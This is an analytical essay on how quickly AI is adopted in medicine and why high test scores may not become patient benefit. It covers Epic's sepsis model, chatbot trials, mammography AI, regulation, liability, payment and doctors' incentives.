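Some hospitals have begun to offer their own chatbots. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched one called Patient GPT, and Sutter Health in California offers one called Emmie, according to the Miami Herald's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided*. These launches don't show how many patients use the chatbots. The Congressional Research Service reports that in March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a generative AI product for patients from a company called RecovryAI. That status can speed up the FDA's review, but it doesn't allow the company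 to sell the product.

Patients could begin asking general chatbots about their symptoms without a trial, FDA authorisation or billing code, all of which the eye exam needed. Measuring medicine's use of AI only through hospitals and insurers therefore misses what may be its most common autonomous use.

### Does "deployment is not diffusion" still hold?

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust most statistics about rapid adoption. "Deployment is not diffusion", they write in AI as Normal Technology. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how many people use it, for how long and for what. In one of their examples, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

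Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same test to doctors. An AMA survey found that a majority were using AI, but the two point out that this included mundane work such as transcribing dictated notes. They consider asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis a more serious use, and only 12% of doctors did that in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

Those percentages match the AMA's category "assistive diagnosis", which mentions neither chatbots nor second opinions. A doctor whose software marks suspicious spots on a scan could also have ticked it. The share who ask a chatbot about a diagnosis may therefore have been lower than Narayanan and Kapoor say. That share may also have grown faster than the category, if new chatbot users joined a group of constant size already using older software.

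The share of physicians using AI for assistive diagnosis was nearly flat when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, but it has since risen, reaching 17% in 2026. Each survey had between 1,000 and 1,400 respondents, so chance could easily explain the one-point rise they cite but is unlikely to explain the five-point rise since.

Their broader point is still partly right. Physicians are still far more likely to use AI for reading and paperwork than for diagnosis, so the headline figure of 72%, and especially 81%, overstates how much AI is used in clinical decisions. The warning about deployment applies even better to the FDA's list and to hospitals' new chatbots, because those numbers measure availability rather than use. It applies less well to the AMA's 72%, because those physicians say they use the tools.

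Research summaries are hard to classify as either mundane or serious work. They were a minor use of AI in 2024 and are now the most common one. Looking up the standard of care is routine, but the answer can change what a doctor prescribes. If the summary is wrong and the doctor does not check it, the patient may get the wrong treatment even though no AI made a diagnosis. So the growth since 2024 includes some of the clinical influence that Narayanan and Kapoor thought was mostly missing.

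Full diffusion also requires doctors and hospitals to change how they work, and the evidence on this supports the view that AI spreads slowly. In the AMA survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source. Of those who had received some, only 11% had received a lot.

Doctors' plans are a poor guide to how much they will use AI. In November 2024, 51% of the physicians the AMA asked said they already used AI for assistive diagnosis or would within a year. Fourteen months later, 17% used it. The AMA may have asked about plans only if physicians found the task relevant, as it did in 2026. But 54% found it relevant in 2024, and 51% of that group would be about 28% of all physicians, still well above 17%. Plans for research summaries were much closer, with 55% saying they used AI for them or would within a year and 39% later using it. In the 2026 survey, 45% of those who find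 AI relevant to diagnosis expect to be using it by the end of the year, but the 2024 plans suggest that many of them won't be.

The premise that medicine adopts AI slowly is therefore too broad. American doctors have quickly adopted tools they can start using on their own and whose output they can check. Products that need a hospital, an insurer or a regulator to act first have mostly spread more slowly, though AI scribes are a partial exception. A forecaster who cites medicine therefore has to say which of these kinds of AI they expect AI in the rest of the economy to resemble. The speed of adoption doesn't show whether the fast-spreading tools help patients.

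The table compares the uses, with American figures throughout. Its categories for degree of autonomy come from a scale that the AMA introduced in 2022, which *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* describes. The scale distinguishes between software that processes information, software that makes recommendations for a clinician to judge, and software that completes a task by itself.

| Use | Speed of uptake | Intensity of use | Degree of autonomy |
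|---|---|---|---|
| Reference chatbots for doctors | Very fast: 13% of physicians in 2024, 39% in 2026 | Daily for 40% of doctors, by one company's own estimate | Assistive: summarises or recommends |
| Note-writing | Fast among health systems, moderate among physicians: 21% to 28% for visit notes and similar records | No independent figure for notes per doctor | Assistive: drafts a note that the doctor signs |
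| Assistive diagnosis | Flat to 2024, then moderate: 12% to 17% | No figure for how often doctors ask | Assistive: recommends |
| Hospital prediction models | Unclear, as many doctors cannot tell whether they use one | Can run constantly; how often staff act on alerts varies and is rarely known | Assistive: warns or recommends |
| Cleared imaging devices | Fast for products (1,614 AI devices of all kinds), slow for billed use | Billed for about 1 in 1,900 privately insured adults over six years; unbilled use unknown | Mostly assistive |
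| Autonomous eye exam | Very slow: flat from 2021 to 2023 | About 59 uses per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2023 | Autonomous |
| Patients' own chatbots | Probably fast, judging by doctors' guesses | Unknown | No professional reviews the answers |

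## Why high test scores may not become patient benefit

A tool can score well on tests and spread through hospitals without any sign that patients are healthier. There are three possible explanations. The test may have *overstated capability*, so the tool was never as good at the clinical job as its score suggested. There may have been a *failure in use*, meaning the tool was good enough but staff, patients or hospitals did not turn its output into better care. Or there may be an *unmeasured benefit*, meaning patients have gained in a way no study has been able to detect.

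Only a failure in use is evidence of friction. If a test overstated a system's capability, the hospital was not slow to benefit from a doctor-level system, because it never had one. Anyone who measures the translation gap from that test starts counting too early. Such a case can still be a reason to expect slow economic change, since it suggests that AI is less capable than its scores imply. But a better model could remove that obstacle without any change in how hospitals work, whereas friction might remain however good the models became.

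### What medical tests measure

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A medical licensing question has weak construct validity as a test of doctoring because its writer has already done much of the doctor's work by picking out the symptoms that matter, dropping most of the irrelevant ones and making sure that one answer is right. A doctor has to get the medical history from a patient who may be frightened or may not think the important symptom worth mentioning.

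In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly complain that the American bar exam rewards recalling information, which language models do very well. They think the only sure way to find out whether an application is useful is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions.

Tests of prediction software can mislead in ways similar to exams. Researchers have to decide what counts as a case of the disease, which patients to include, and how much of each patient's record to give the software before it makes a prediction. All three decisions affected the reported accuracy of Epic's sepsis model.

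### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's software holds the records of 54% of American patients, according to a statement by its chief executive in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 the company released a model that uses those records to give hospital patients a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's reported accuracy as 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

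Hundreds of hospitals already had the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used its scores for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays. The model's accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was 0.63. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). According to Habib (2021), an editorial on the study, 12% of the alerts were correct.

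Doctors seldom needed even the correct alerts, because they gave most of those patients antibiotics in time anyway. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, so one alert in 38 was potentially useful.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues looked for the reason in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time excluding more of its later predictions.

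| Predictions counted | Accuracy | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The model looked excellent when the test included predictions made after doctors had acted, but it did slightly worse than chance on predictions made before then. The middle row, which shows the usual way to test such a model, also overstates the model's performance, because in about 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition.

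Kamran and colleagues call the problem *label leakage* because the input data contain traces of the answer, such as the antibiotic orders. The live model could use these orders, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor write, but an order appeared only after a doctor had begun to suspect an infection. Blood cultures were also a clue. When the researchers tested the four kinds of order separately, accuracy dropped most, to 0.53, for predictions made before a blood culture.

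Epic's definition of a sepsis case probably made the problem worse. According to the University of Michigan, the company dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict when doctors would act. At Michigan, the model was clearly less capable than claimed. Its scores contained no early warning, so better staff training or a smoother workflow could not have produced one.

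Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Accuracy dropped slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. False alarms remained common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

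How good the new version looks still depends on the design of the test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for almost six months without showing staff the scores. Accuracy was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, accuracy was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. More than two thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The model can easily give someone with a sprained wrist a lower score than someone with sepsis, and thousands of such comparisons raise the average.

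The formal definition may also put the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition that Epic's second version is trained on. A model could predict that moment correctly and still warn doctors later than they would like.

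But the first version does seem to have helped patients in Cleveland. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 patients in one emergency department to usual sepsis care with or without a computer warning. The warning flagged the patient's record and notified the department's pharmacist. Patients with the warning received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over the following 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. MetroHealth, which ran the study, confirms that the tool was Epic's, and since the trial took place in 2019, it must have been the first version.

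One small trial at a single hospital is not conclusive. The researchers also tested the model and the pharmacist's alert together, and the pharmacist may have mattered more. Still, the model's accuracy varied greatly from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier studies of the first version. A mediocre warning may also help in a busy emergency department where nobody has yet examined the patient, but add nothing on a ward where doctors are already watching for sepsis.

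In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its model, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the model as evidence of slow diffusion, but the Michigan study supports their point about construct validity much better.

### Doctors and patients with chatbots

A failure in use occurs when a tool does well by itself but the people who have it gain little. Several experiments with AI show this pattern. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites two that involved doctors. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and either way they did worse than the AI alone.

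The other was a trial of diagnosis, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Written cases suit a language model because someone has already examined the patient and summarised the findings. That doesn't explain why the doctors gained so little from a tool that was outscoring them, since they had the same summaries. Bean and colleagues point to research showing that health professionals often struggle to judge AI recommendations and combine them with their own views.

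In a follow-up trial in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases in which they had to decide how to manage a patient rather than diagnose a disease. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. We therefore can't conclude from the 2024 result that doctors generally do worse than the AI they are using.

Bean and colleagues ran an experiment in which they gave 1,298 adults from the UK public one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own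 knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%. These people were no better at choosing what to do than the fourth group, which had no assigned chatbot. The fourth group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

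In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so their accuracy had fallen by about 26 percentage points before users had to decide whether to accept the advice. Often the user had left something out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

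About half of the remaining correct suggestions did not appear in the participants' final answers. The advice was hard to use. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only 34% of the suggestions were correct, and someone without medical training had little basis for choosing between them.

Part of this shortfall arises because test scores overstate what the chatbot can do. Asking the right questions is a medical skill, and a test that supplies the full scenario does not measure it. The rest looks more like a failure in how people used the chatbot, although one that made fewer wrong suggestions would also have been easier to use well.

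Two kinds of test without human participants would not have predicted the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models licensing-exam questions on the same topics, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. The researchers then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients got better results than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of the real people.

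The experiment has limits. Participants were acting out a script, whereas someone with a real headache knows more about it than a script can include and has more reason to press for an answer. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but only another trial with real people would show whether that is enough.

### Old and new software in breast screening

Radiologists came to use computer-aided detection, the older mammography software, for most American screening mammograms, but it didn't improve their accuracy. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published one of the largest evaluations, which compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 that they read without it. With the software, radiologists caught no larger share of cancers (sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it) and raised false alarms about as often (specificity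 was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it).

The Swedish MASAI trial had a better result. AI raised sensitivity by almost seven percentage points without lowering specificity, and epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that the gain was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Unlike the older software, the AI also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The hospitals therefore changed how they used their radiologists' time, whereas American clinics had mostly kept the same reading process and added the software's marks to it.

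The new workflow may not explain the whole difference, because the software had changed too. MASAI used a modern system, while the older products came from an earlier generation of pattern recognition. The comparison groups also differed, since two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden and only one does in the United States. No trial has tested the old software in the new workflow, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

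MASAI comes closer than the chatbot trials to showing a benefit to patients. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, from ecancer, reports a 12% fall in interval cancers. That works out at about 82 women with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. According to epocrates, the AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive kinds. This is more encouraging, because those are the cancers that screening most needs to prevent.

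The extra cancers that radiologists found at screening are harder to interpret. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these, which doctors call *overdiagnosis*, exposes a woman to treatment she did not need. Sensitivity rises whether the additional cancers are dangerous or harmless. Only longer follow-up, ideally including deaths, could show how many women benefited. MASAI may therefore have produced a benefit that has not yet been measured, and the evidence for it is better than for most other candidates.

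### Better decisions in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes problems Penda Health had with two tools before it tested AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes during a visit. Penda first built decision-tree reminders into its record system, but fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients its clinicians see in a day. It then tried an assistant based on a language model. Some care improved, but Penda concluded that the tool had to interrupt at the right moments without wearing clinicians out with alerts, and that staff needed help to start using it. Penda then redesigned the assistant as AI Consult.

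The 2025 study compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, and independent doctors checked a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The later randomised trial also found better decisions, but treatment failed for about 2% of patients with or without the tool.

Penda's trial was far too small to detect a plausible benefit. If every treatment failure came from a clinical error and AI Consult prevented 15% of those errors, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.7%. By the formula used earlier for eye screening, a trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Penda's had 9,691 in total. The real effect would probably be even smaller, because many patients fail to recover for reasons unrelated to the clinician.

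The tool may still have done nothing for patients' health, since most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician decides. But the trial's results are also consistent with a modest benefit, so they don't prove friction.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A case is evidence that a test score overstated a tool's capability if the tool's accuracy is well below that score in real use. Accuracy in real use should be measured on the patients the tool is meant for, using only the information available when the decision is made.

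If an AI tool's accuracy holds up, the next step is to compare the decisions people make with and without it. If their decisions do not improve, that is evidence that the problem lies in how people use the tool. If decisions improve but health does not, the interpretation depends on whether the study could have detected the health gain those decisions might plausibly produce. If it could not, the tool may still benefit patients, but nobody has shown that it does. Otherwise, either a later problem, such as a shortage of drugs, prevented the gain, or the better decisions mattered less to patients' health than the researchers assumed.

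| Case | Deciding evidence | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first version at Michigan | Accuracy of 0.47 before doctors acted | Overstated capability |
| Epic's first version at MetroHealth | Earlier antibiotics and more days out of hospital | None needed, if the result holds up |
| Epic's second version | Better accuracy in real use, but Wong and colleagues did not study its effect on deaths | Unmeasured benefit possible |
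| Doctors diagnosing with GPT-4 | Little gain from a model that outscored them on the same written cases | Failure in use |
| The public with chatbots | Right condition in about 69% of conversations, and in at most 34.5% of final answers | Overstated capability, then mostly failure in use |
| Older mammography software | No gain in accuracy when radiologists used it | Overstated capability, unless radiologists ignored good marks |
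| MASAI | Higher sensitivity, with too few interval cancers to confirm a fall | Unmeasured benefit possible |
| Penda | Better decisions, in a trial too small to detect a plausible gain in health | Unmeasured benefit possible |

Epic's model appears three times because each verdict applies to one version of a tool in one setting. The verdicts on chatbots could also change with a new version or setting. Suppose Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a newer model that asked better questions and mentioned the right condition in 95% of conversations. If people still left that condition out of most of their answers, the new experiment would be much stronger evidence of friction than the original.

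## What delays an AI system that works

An AI tool that is accurate on the right patients and improves doctors' decisions can still take years to reach most of the people it would help. Someone has to show that it is safe, a regulator may have to clear it, and the law has to establish who pays if it injures a patient. An insurer has to cover it, or patients have to buy it themselves. Doctors' organisations, which influence the rules, may resist it, and clinics may have to reorganise before they gain much from it.

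Forecasters need to know how each of these frictions changes as AI improves. If a friction shrinks as models get better, the delays it caused in the past are a poor guide to how fast a much better system would spread. Using medicine to predict how AI will spread through the wider economy therefore depends on frictions that stay the same or grow.

### Proving that a system is safe

The rarer a harm is, the more cases it takes to rule it out. In January 2026, for example, Utah announced a pilot that lets Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written for patients with long-term conditions. In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of drugs can leave that phase only after 250 prescriptions within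 the group and with the state's approval.

If a system makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 1.2%, which still allows a serious error for one patient in 83. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

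A better system passes a fixed test sooner because it fails less often, so AI progress shortens this delay. But if regulators demand more of better systems, the number of cases needed rises in proportion. Software that handles thousands of requests a day could collect those cases within weeks if harm shows up quickly. Higher volume would speed up testing much less in breast screening, where missed cancers are slow to appear.

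Utah also judges AI systems by how often they agree with doctors, which works better for mediocre systems than for excellent ones. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments in the state, needs at least 95% agreement with the reviewing doctors before they can check less. The AI must also never miss a case that should go straight to a doctor. In the Doctronic pilot, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides from the State of Utah. Agreement is a sensible test for a system that might be worse than a doctor. But it lowers a system's score whenever the system is right and the doctor is wrong, so it stops tracking improvement once the AI is better than its reviewers.

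### Clearance, lawsuits and fees

Device regulation caused only a small part of the delay to the AI eye exam, which the FDA authorised the year after its main trial finished. Better AI probably does little to shorten such a review, and it can make review necessary for products that would otherwise be exempt. The law exempts software whose advice clinicians can check, but this exemption doesn't cover a system that acts without a clinician. A company might therefore sell an advisory product for years without the FDA's permission, and need it only when the product becomes good enough to work alone.

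Liability discourages doctors from following AI in the cases where it could help most. Fooken and colleagues cite a 2019 legal analysis by Price, Gerke and Cohen, which found that the law tends to favour doctors who follow the standard of care over those who follow an AI recommendation. For example, if a doctor gives an unusual dose that an AI system recommended and the patient is harmed, a lawyer can point to the departure from normal practice. A doctor who gives the usual dose instead is fairly safe, even if the AI was right.

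When an AI system works autonomously, it is less clear whom the patient should sue. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, found Utah's contract with Doctronic unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state has since clarified the terms. Each prescription now goes out under the licence of a doctor who oversees the system, and this will still apply in later phases, when no doctor will make the decision beforehand. The company must insure itself or carry malpractice cover for AI, and it may not broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm.

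More accurate AI should mean fewer injuries and cheaper insurance, but it does not settle who is responsible for the injuries that remain. If using AI became the standard of care, doctors would take a legal risk by ignoring it rather than by using it. The standard depends on what other doctors do, so this change would come after wide adoption and could not start it.

Payment can speed up adoption as well as delay it. Computer-aided mammography spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Radiologists still read each mammogram and billed for reading it, so the new payment did not threaten their existing fees. If Medicare's payment caused the spread, a fee was enough to get a product adopted before anyone had shown that it was beneficial. The timing doesn't prove this, since radiologists may have been becoming more interested in the software anyway.

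A fee did not speed adoption of the AI eye exam the way it did for mammography software. Radiologists who bought the mammography software already had the patient, the X-ray and the time set aside to read it. A primary care clinic that wants to offer the eye exam needs a camera, someone to operate it and a few extra minutes in the visit. Payment seems to speed adoption most when little else has to change.

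Autonomous AI also fits badly into Medicare's fee system. Holland & Knight point out that fees for doctors' services cover the clinician's work, practice costs and liability for each encounter. Most of the cost of autonomous AI comes before the first patient, and each further use costs almost nothing. A fee high enough to repay the developer makes every extra test nearly pure profit, which encourages needless testing, but the developer may never recover its investment if the fee is close to the cost of one more use. The problem gets worse as AI needs less human labour.

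### When better AI costs doctors income

Doctors help write the rules on AI because regulators and insurers need their expertise. As evidence that this influence can affect money, Fooken and colleagues cite findings that medical specialties with closer ties to the committee that advises Medicare on fees obtain higher prices, and that political spending by physician groups influences state laws on what other health workers may do.

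In 2020 two American radiology organisations sent the FDA comments on AI. They supported systems that assist radiologists and opposed systems that interpret scans without a physician's confirmation, including those that only pick out normal scans. They argued that AI's performance was uncertain and could vary between sites. The record of Epic's sepsis model shows that this worry was reasonable. We cannot tell from the letter how much income mattered to the organisations. Fooken and colleagues do not claim to know, but their preprint uses a mathematical model to work out what would happen if income did matter.

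In the model, a *review* is a professional's paid interpretation and written report, and *providers* are the professionals and practices that earn money from reviews. AI capability, q, is measured against the difficulty of a typical report. When an insurer switches a case to care with AI, providers gain on average

s(q) = bΦ(q) − θeΦ(q − δ).

- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which here converts capability into a share of reports. Φ(q) is the share that AI can assist with, so at q = 0 it can assist with half.
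- b is what providers save on a report when AI assists with it.
- δ is the extra capability AI needs to produce a report with no professional involved, so Φ(q − δ) is the share of reports it can replace.
- e is the number of paid reviews per case that AI eventually replaces.
- θ is the providers' margin on a review, meaning the fee minus the value of the professional's time.

The preprint's example sets the fee for a review at 1 and the value of the professional's time at half of that, so θ = 1/2. It also sets b = 1/4, e = 1 and δ = 1. With these values, assistance saves providers a quarter of a fee, while each lost review costs them half a fee.

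The gain peaks where the savings from slightly better AI equal the income lost to it. With these numbers that happens at

q = δ/2 + ln(b/θe)/δ = 0.5 + ln(0.5) ≈ −0.19.

The table shows the gain at several levels of capability. Its last two columns add a policymaker who chooses the share of cases in which to pay for AI. This policymaker is open to lobbying and values a dollar of benefit to patients at only 75 cents of provider income. An independent body decides how many reviews patients need. In the preprint's example, adoption then falls short of the best level for patients by −s(q)/1.5.

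| Capability q | Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can replace | Provider gain s(q) | Best adoption for patients | Adoption chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | +0.028 | 42% | 43% |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | +0.048 | 44% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | +0.046 | 45% | 48% |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | −0.040 | 48% | 46% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | −0.176 | 52% | 40% |
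| 3 | nearly 100% | 98% | −0.239 | 55% | 39% |

When AI is weak, it measures things and prepares images, while the professional still writes the report and collects the fee. Providers push for slightly more of this kind of AI than is best for patients. As AI improves, there are fewer additional reports it can assist with, and more of each improvement goes into replacing paid work. Providers' savings and losses cancel out at a capability of about 0.69, and above that level they switch from lobbying for AI to lobbying against it.

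As AI improves, it becomes worth using in more cases, so the level of adoption that is best for patients keeps rising. But providers' losses grow faster at first, and as capability rises from about 0.24 to 2.74, they use AI for fewer patients. Adoption rises again beyond that range, but the gap between it and the best level for patients keeps widening towards 17 percentage points.

The policymaker could also reduce the opposition by paying for the AI while requiring a doctor's report that adds less health benefit than it costs. In the example, a policymaker who controls both adoption and reviews requires one such report for every six cases with AI. Adoption then falls short only above a capability of about 1.01, but patients pay for the extra reports. In practice, this arrangement would be hard to distinguish from prudent human oversight, because a rule that a doctor must sign every report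 looks the same whether it protects patients or doctors' fees.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone knows how good the AI is and that fees stay fixed as it improves. It also assumes that providers form one organised group, cannot bill for conventional care in cases switched to AI, and keep the savings even when the AI works alone. If other organisations keep all the income from AI that works alone, opposition starts at a capability of only 0.07. If b is at least as large as θe, opposition never starts. The gap can narrow if better AI lets insurers extend it to complex cases quickly enough.

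Fooken and colleagues chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data, so the 17 points are not a forecast for any real health system. They do predict that professionals will oppose autonomous AI more strongly when paid per review than when paid a salary. Public hospitals in Denmark, where doctors are salaried, would be a good place to test this. Researchers there have already used past scans to study how much work AI could save by reporting normal chest X-rays on its own.

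Doctors' resistance to losing income also does little to explain the slow spread of the AI eye exam. If the exam mainly reaches people who would otherwise not have their eyes checked, it takes little income from eye specialists, so they have little reason to resist it.

### Tools that doctors only half adopt

Doctors can welcome a tool and use it every day, yet change how they work too little for the health system to gain much. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) describes how this could happen with AI scribes in England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS plans to introduce scribes nationally and hopes they will help it meet its target of raising efficiency by 2% a year. A doctor can use the time saved on notes for other work, and the clinic may see no more patients. To see more, the clinic has to change its appointments, booking system and staffing. A doctor who switches to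 a new schedule alone has to work against a clinic still organised around the old one.

In Ercole's model, a doctor can reject the tool, adopt it partially (use it but keep the old routine) or adopt it fully (use it and change the routine). Partial adoption brings an immediate benefit. Full adoption takes more effort and brings less immediate benefit, but it contributes to a shared gain that appears only once enough colleagues have changed their routines too. Doctors copy whichever strategy is working best for the people around them.

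Full adoption beats partial adoption when a doctor's share of the collective gain is larger than

(c_G − c_P) + (b_P − b_G),

where c_G and c_P are the costs of full and partial adoption, and b_G and b_P are their immediate benefits. Take some invented numbers. Full adoption costs 5 and brings 2 straight away, while partial adoption costs 1 and brings 3. The share of the collective gain then has to exceed (5 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 5. Suppose each doctor would receive 10 if everyone changed, and half of that once effective adoption reached 60%. Ercole counts a partial adopter as some fraction of a full one, say a fifth. If x is the share of full adopters and everyone else adopts partially, the tipping point is where

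x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.6,

which gives x = 0.5. With fewer than half of doctors adopting fully, the full adopters drift back to the old routine. With more than half, the others follow them.

The hospital can make the tipping point unreachable. If doctors expect the hospital to keep most of the gain, perhaps by having them see more patients in the time they save, with nothing in return, each doctor's share may never reach 5, however many enthusiastic colleagues they have. Ercole therefore recommends setting the doctors' share by contract before asking them to change, and introducing the tool to whole teams at once.

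It is unclear how better AI would affect this friction. A more accurate scribe makes partial adoption more attractive, and if it adds less to the immediate benefit of full adoption, the tipping point moves further away. An AI system that increases the collective gain brings the tipping point closer. Ercole argues that the most valuable systems are the most likely to stall, but this follows partly from assuming that they also cause more disruption, need more colleagues to take part and give each doctor a smaller share of the gain. A larger collective gain on its own makes full adoption easier. These assumptions may well hold for many systems, but the model has not been fitted to data, so it cannot show that they do.

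In the Swedish breast screening trial, by contrast, the screening programme set the procedure, so radiologists did not each have to decide whether to change. A manager with enough authority can solve much of the coordination problem by changing everyone's routine at the same time. Where doctors organise their own work, every doctor in a clinic could report using a scribe while the clinic's output stays the same.

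### What governments can lift quickly

People who expect faster change can fairly reply that many of these obstacles are policy choices. Legislators decided who may prescribe, and regulators decided which software counts as a device and what insurers pay for. They could change those decisions within months if AI became much better and patients wanted it. Sometimes they can drop a safeguard without visible harm. A 2010 study that Fooken and colleagues cite found no evidence that deaths or complications increased after the removal of a rule requiring physicians to supervise nurse anaesthetists.

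The FDA made one such change in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on clinical decision support software. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation generally counted as a medical device. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. Because the change needed no new law, a later FDA leadership could reverse it without one. It helps only software that advises clinicians, which was already spreading quickly, and does not change the rules for autonomous systems.

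In July 2026 Medicare proposed a broader change, a payment category called Software as a Medical Service, its first for software-based clinical services in their own right. In 2027 it would move 21 billing codes to a new payment track in hospital outpatient care, covering services such as AI that examines retinal images for diabetic eye disease. Holland & Knight still described this as a proposal on 2 November. Even if the change takes effect, payment alone may not be enough to bring such software into wide use, as the history of the AI eye exam suggests.

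Utah has gone furthest in letting AI act without a doctor. Under a 2024 law, its AI office and the agency that regulates a profession can together suspend particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months, and can extend the suspension at most twice, by up to 12 months each time. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements for a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renewed prescriptions, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Payment was no obstacle either, because Doctronic charged patients $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The pilot began with 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances.

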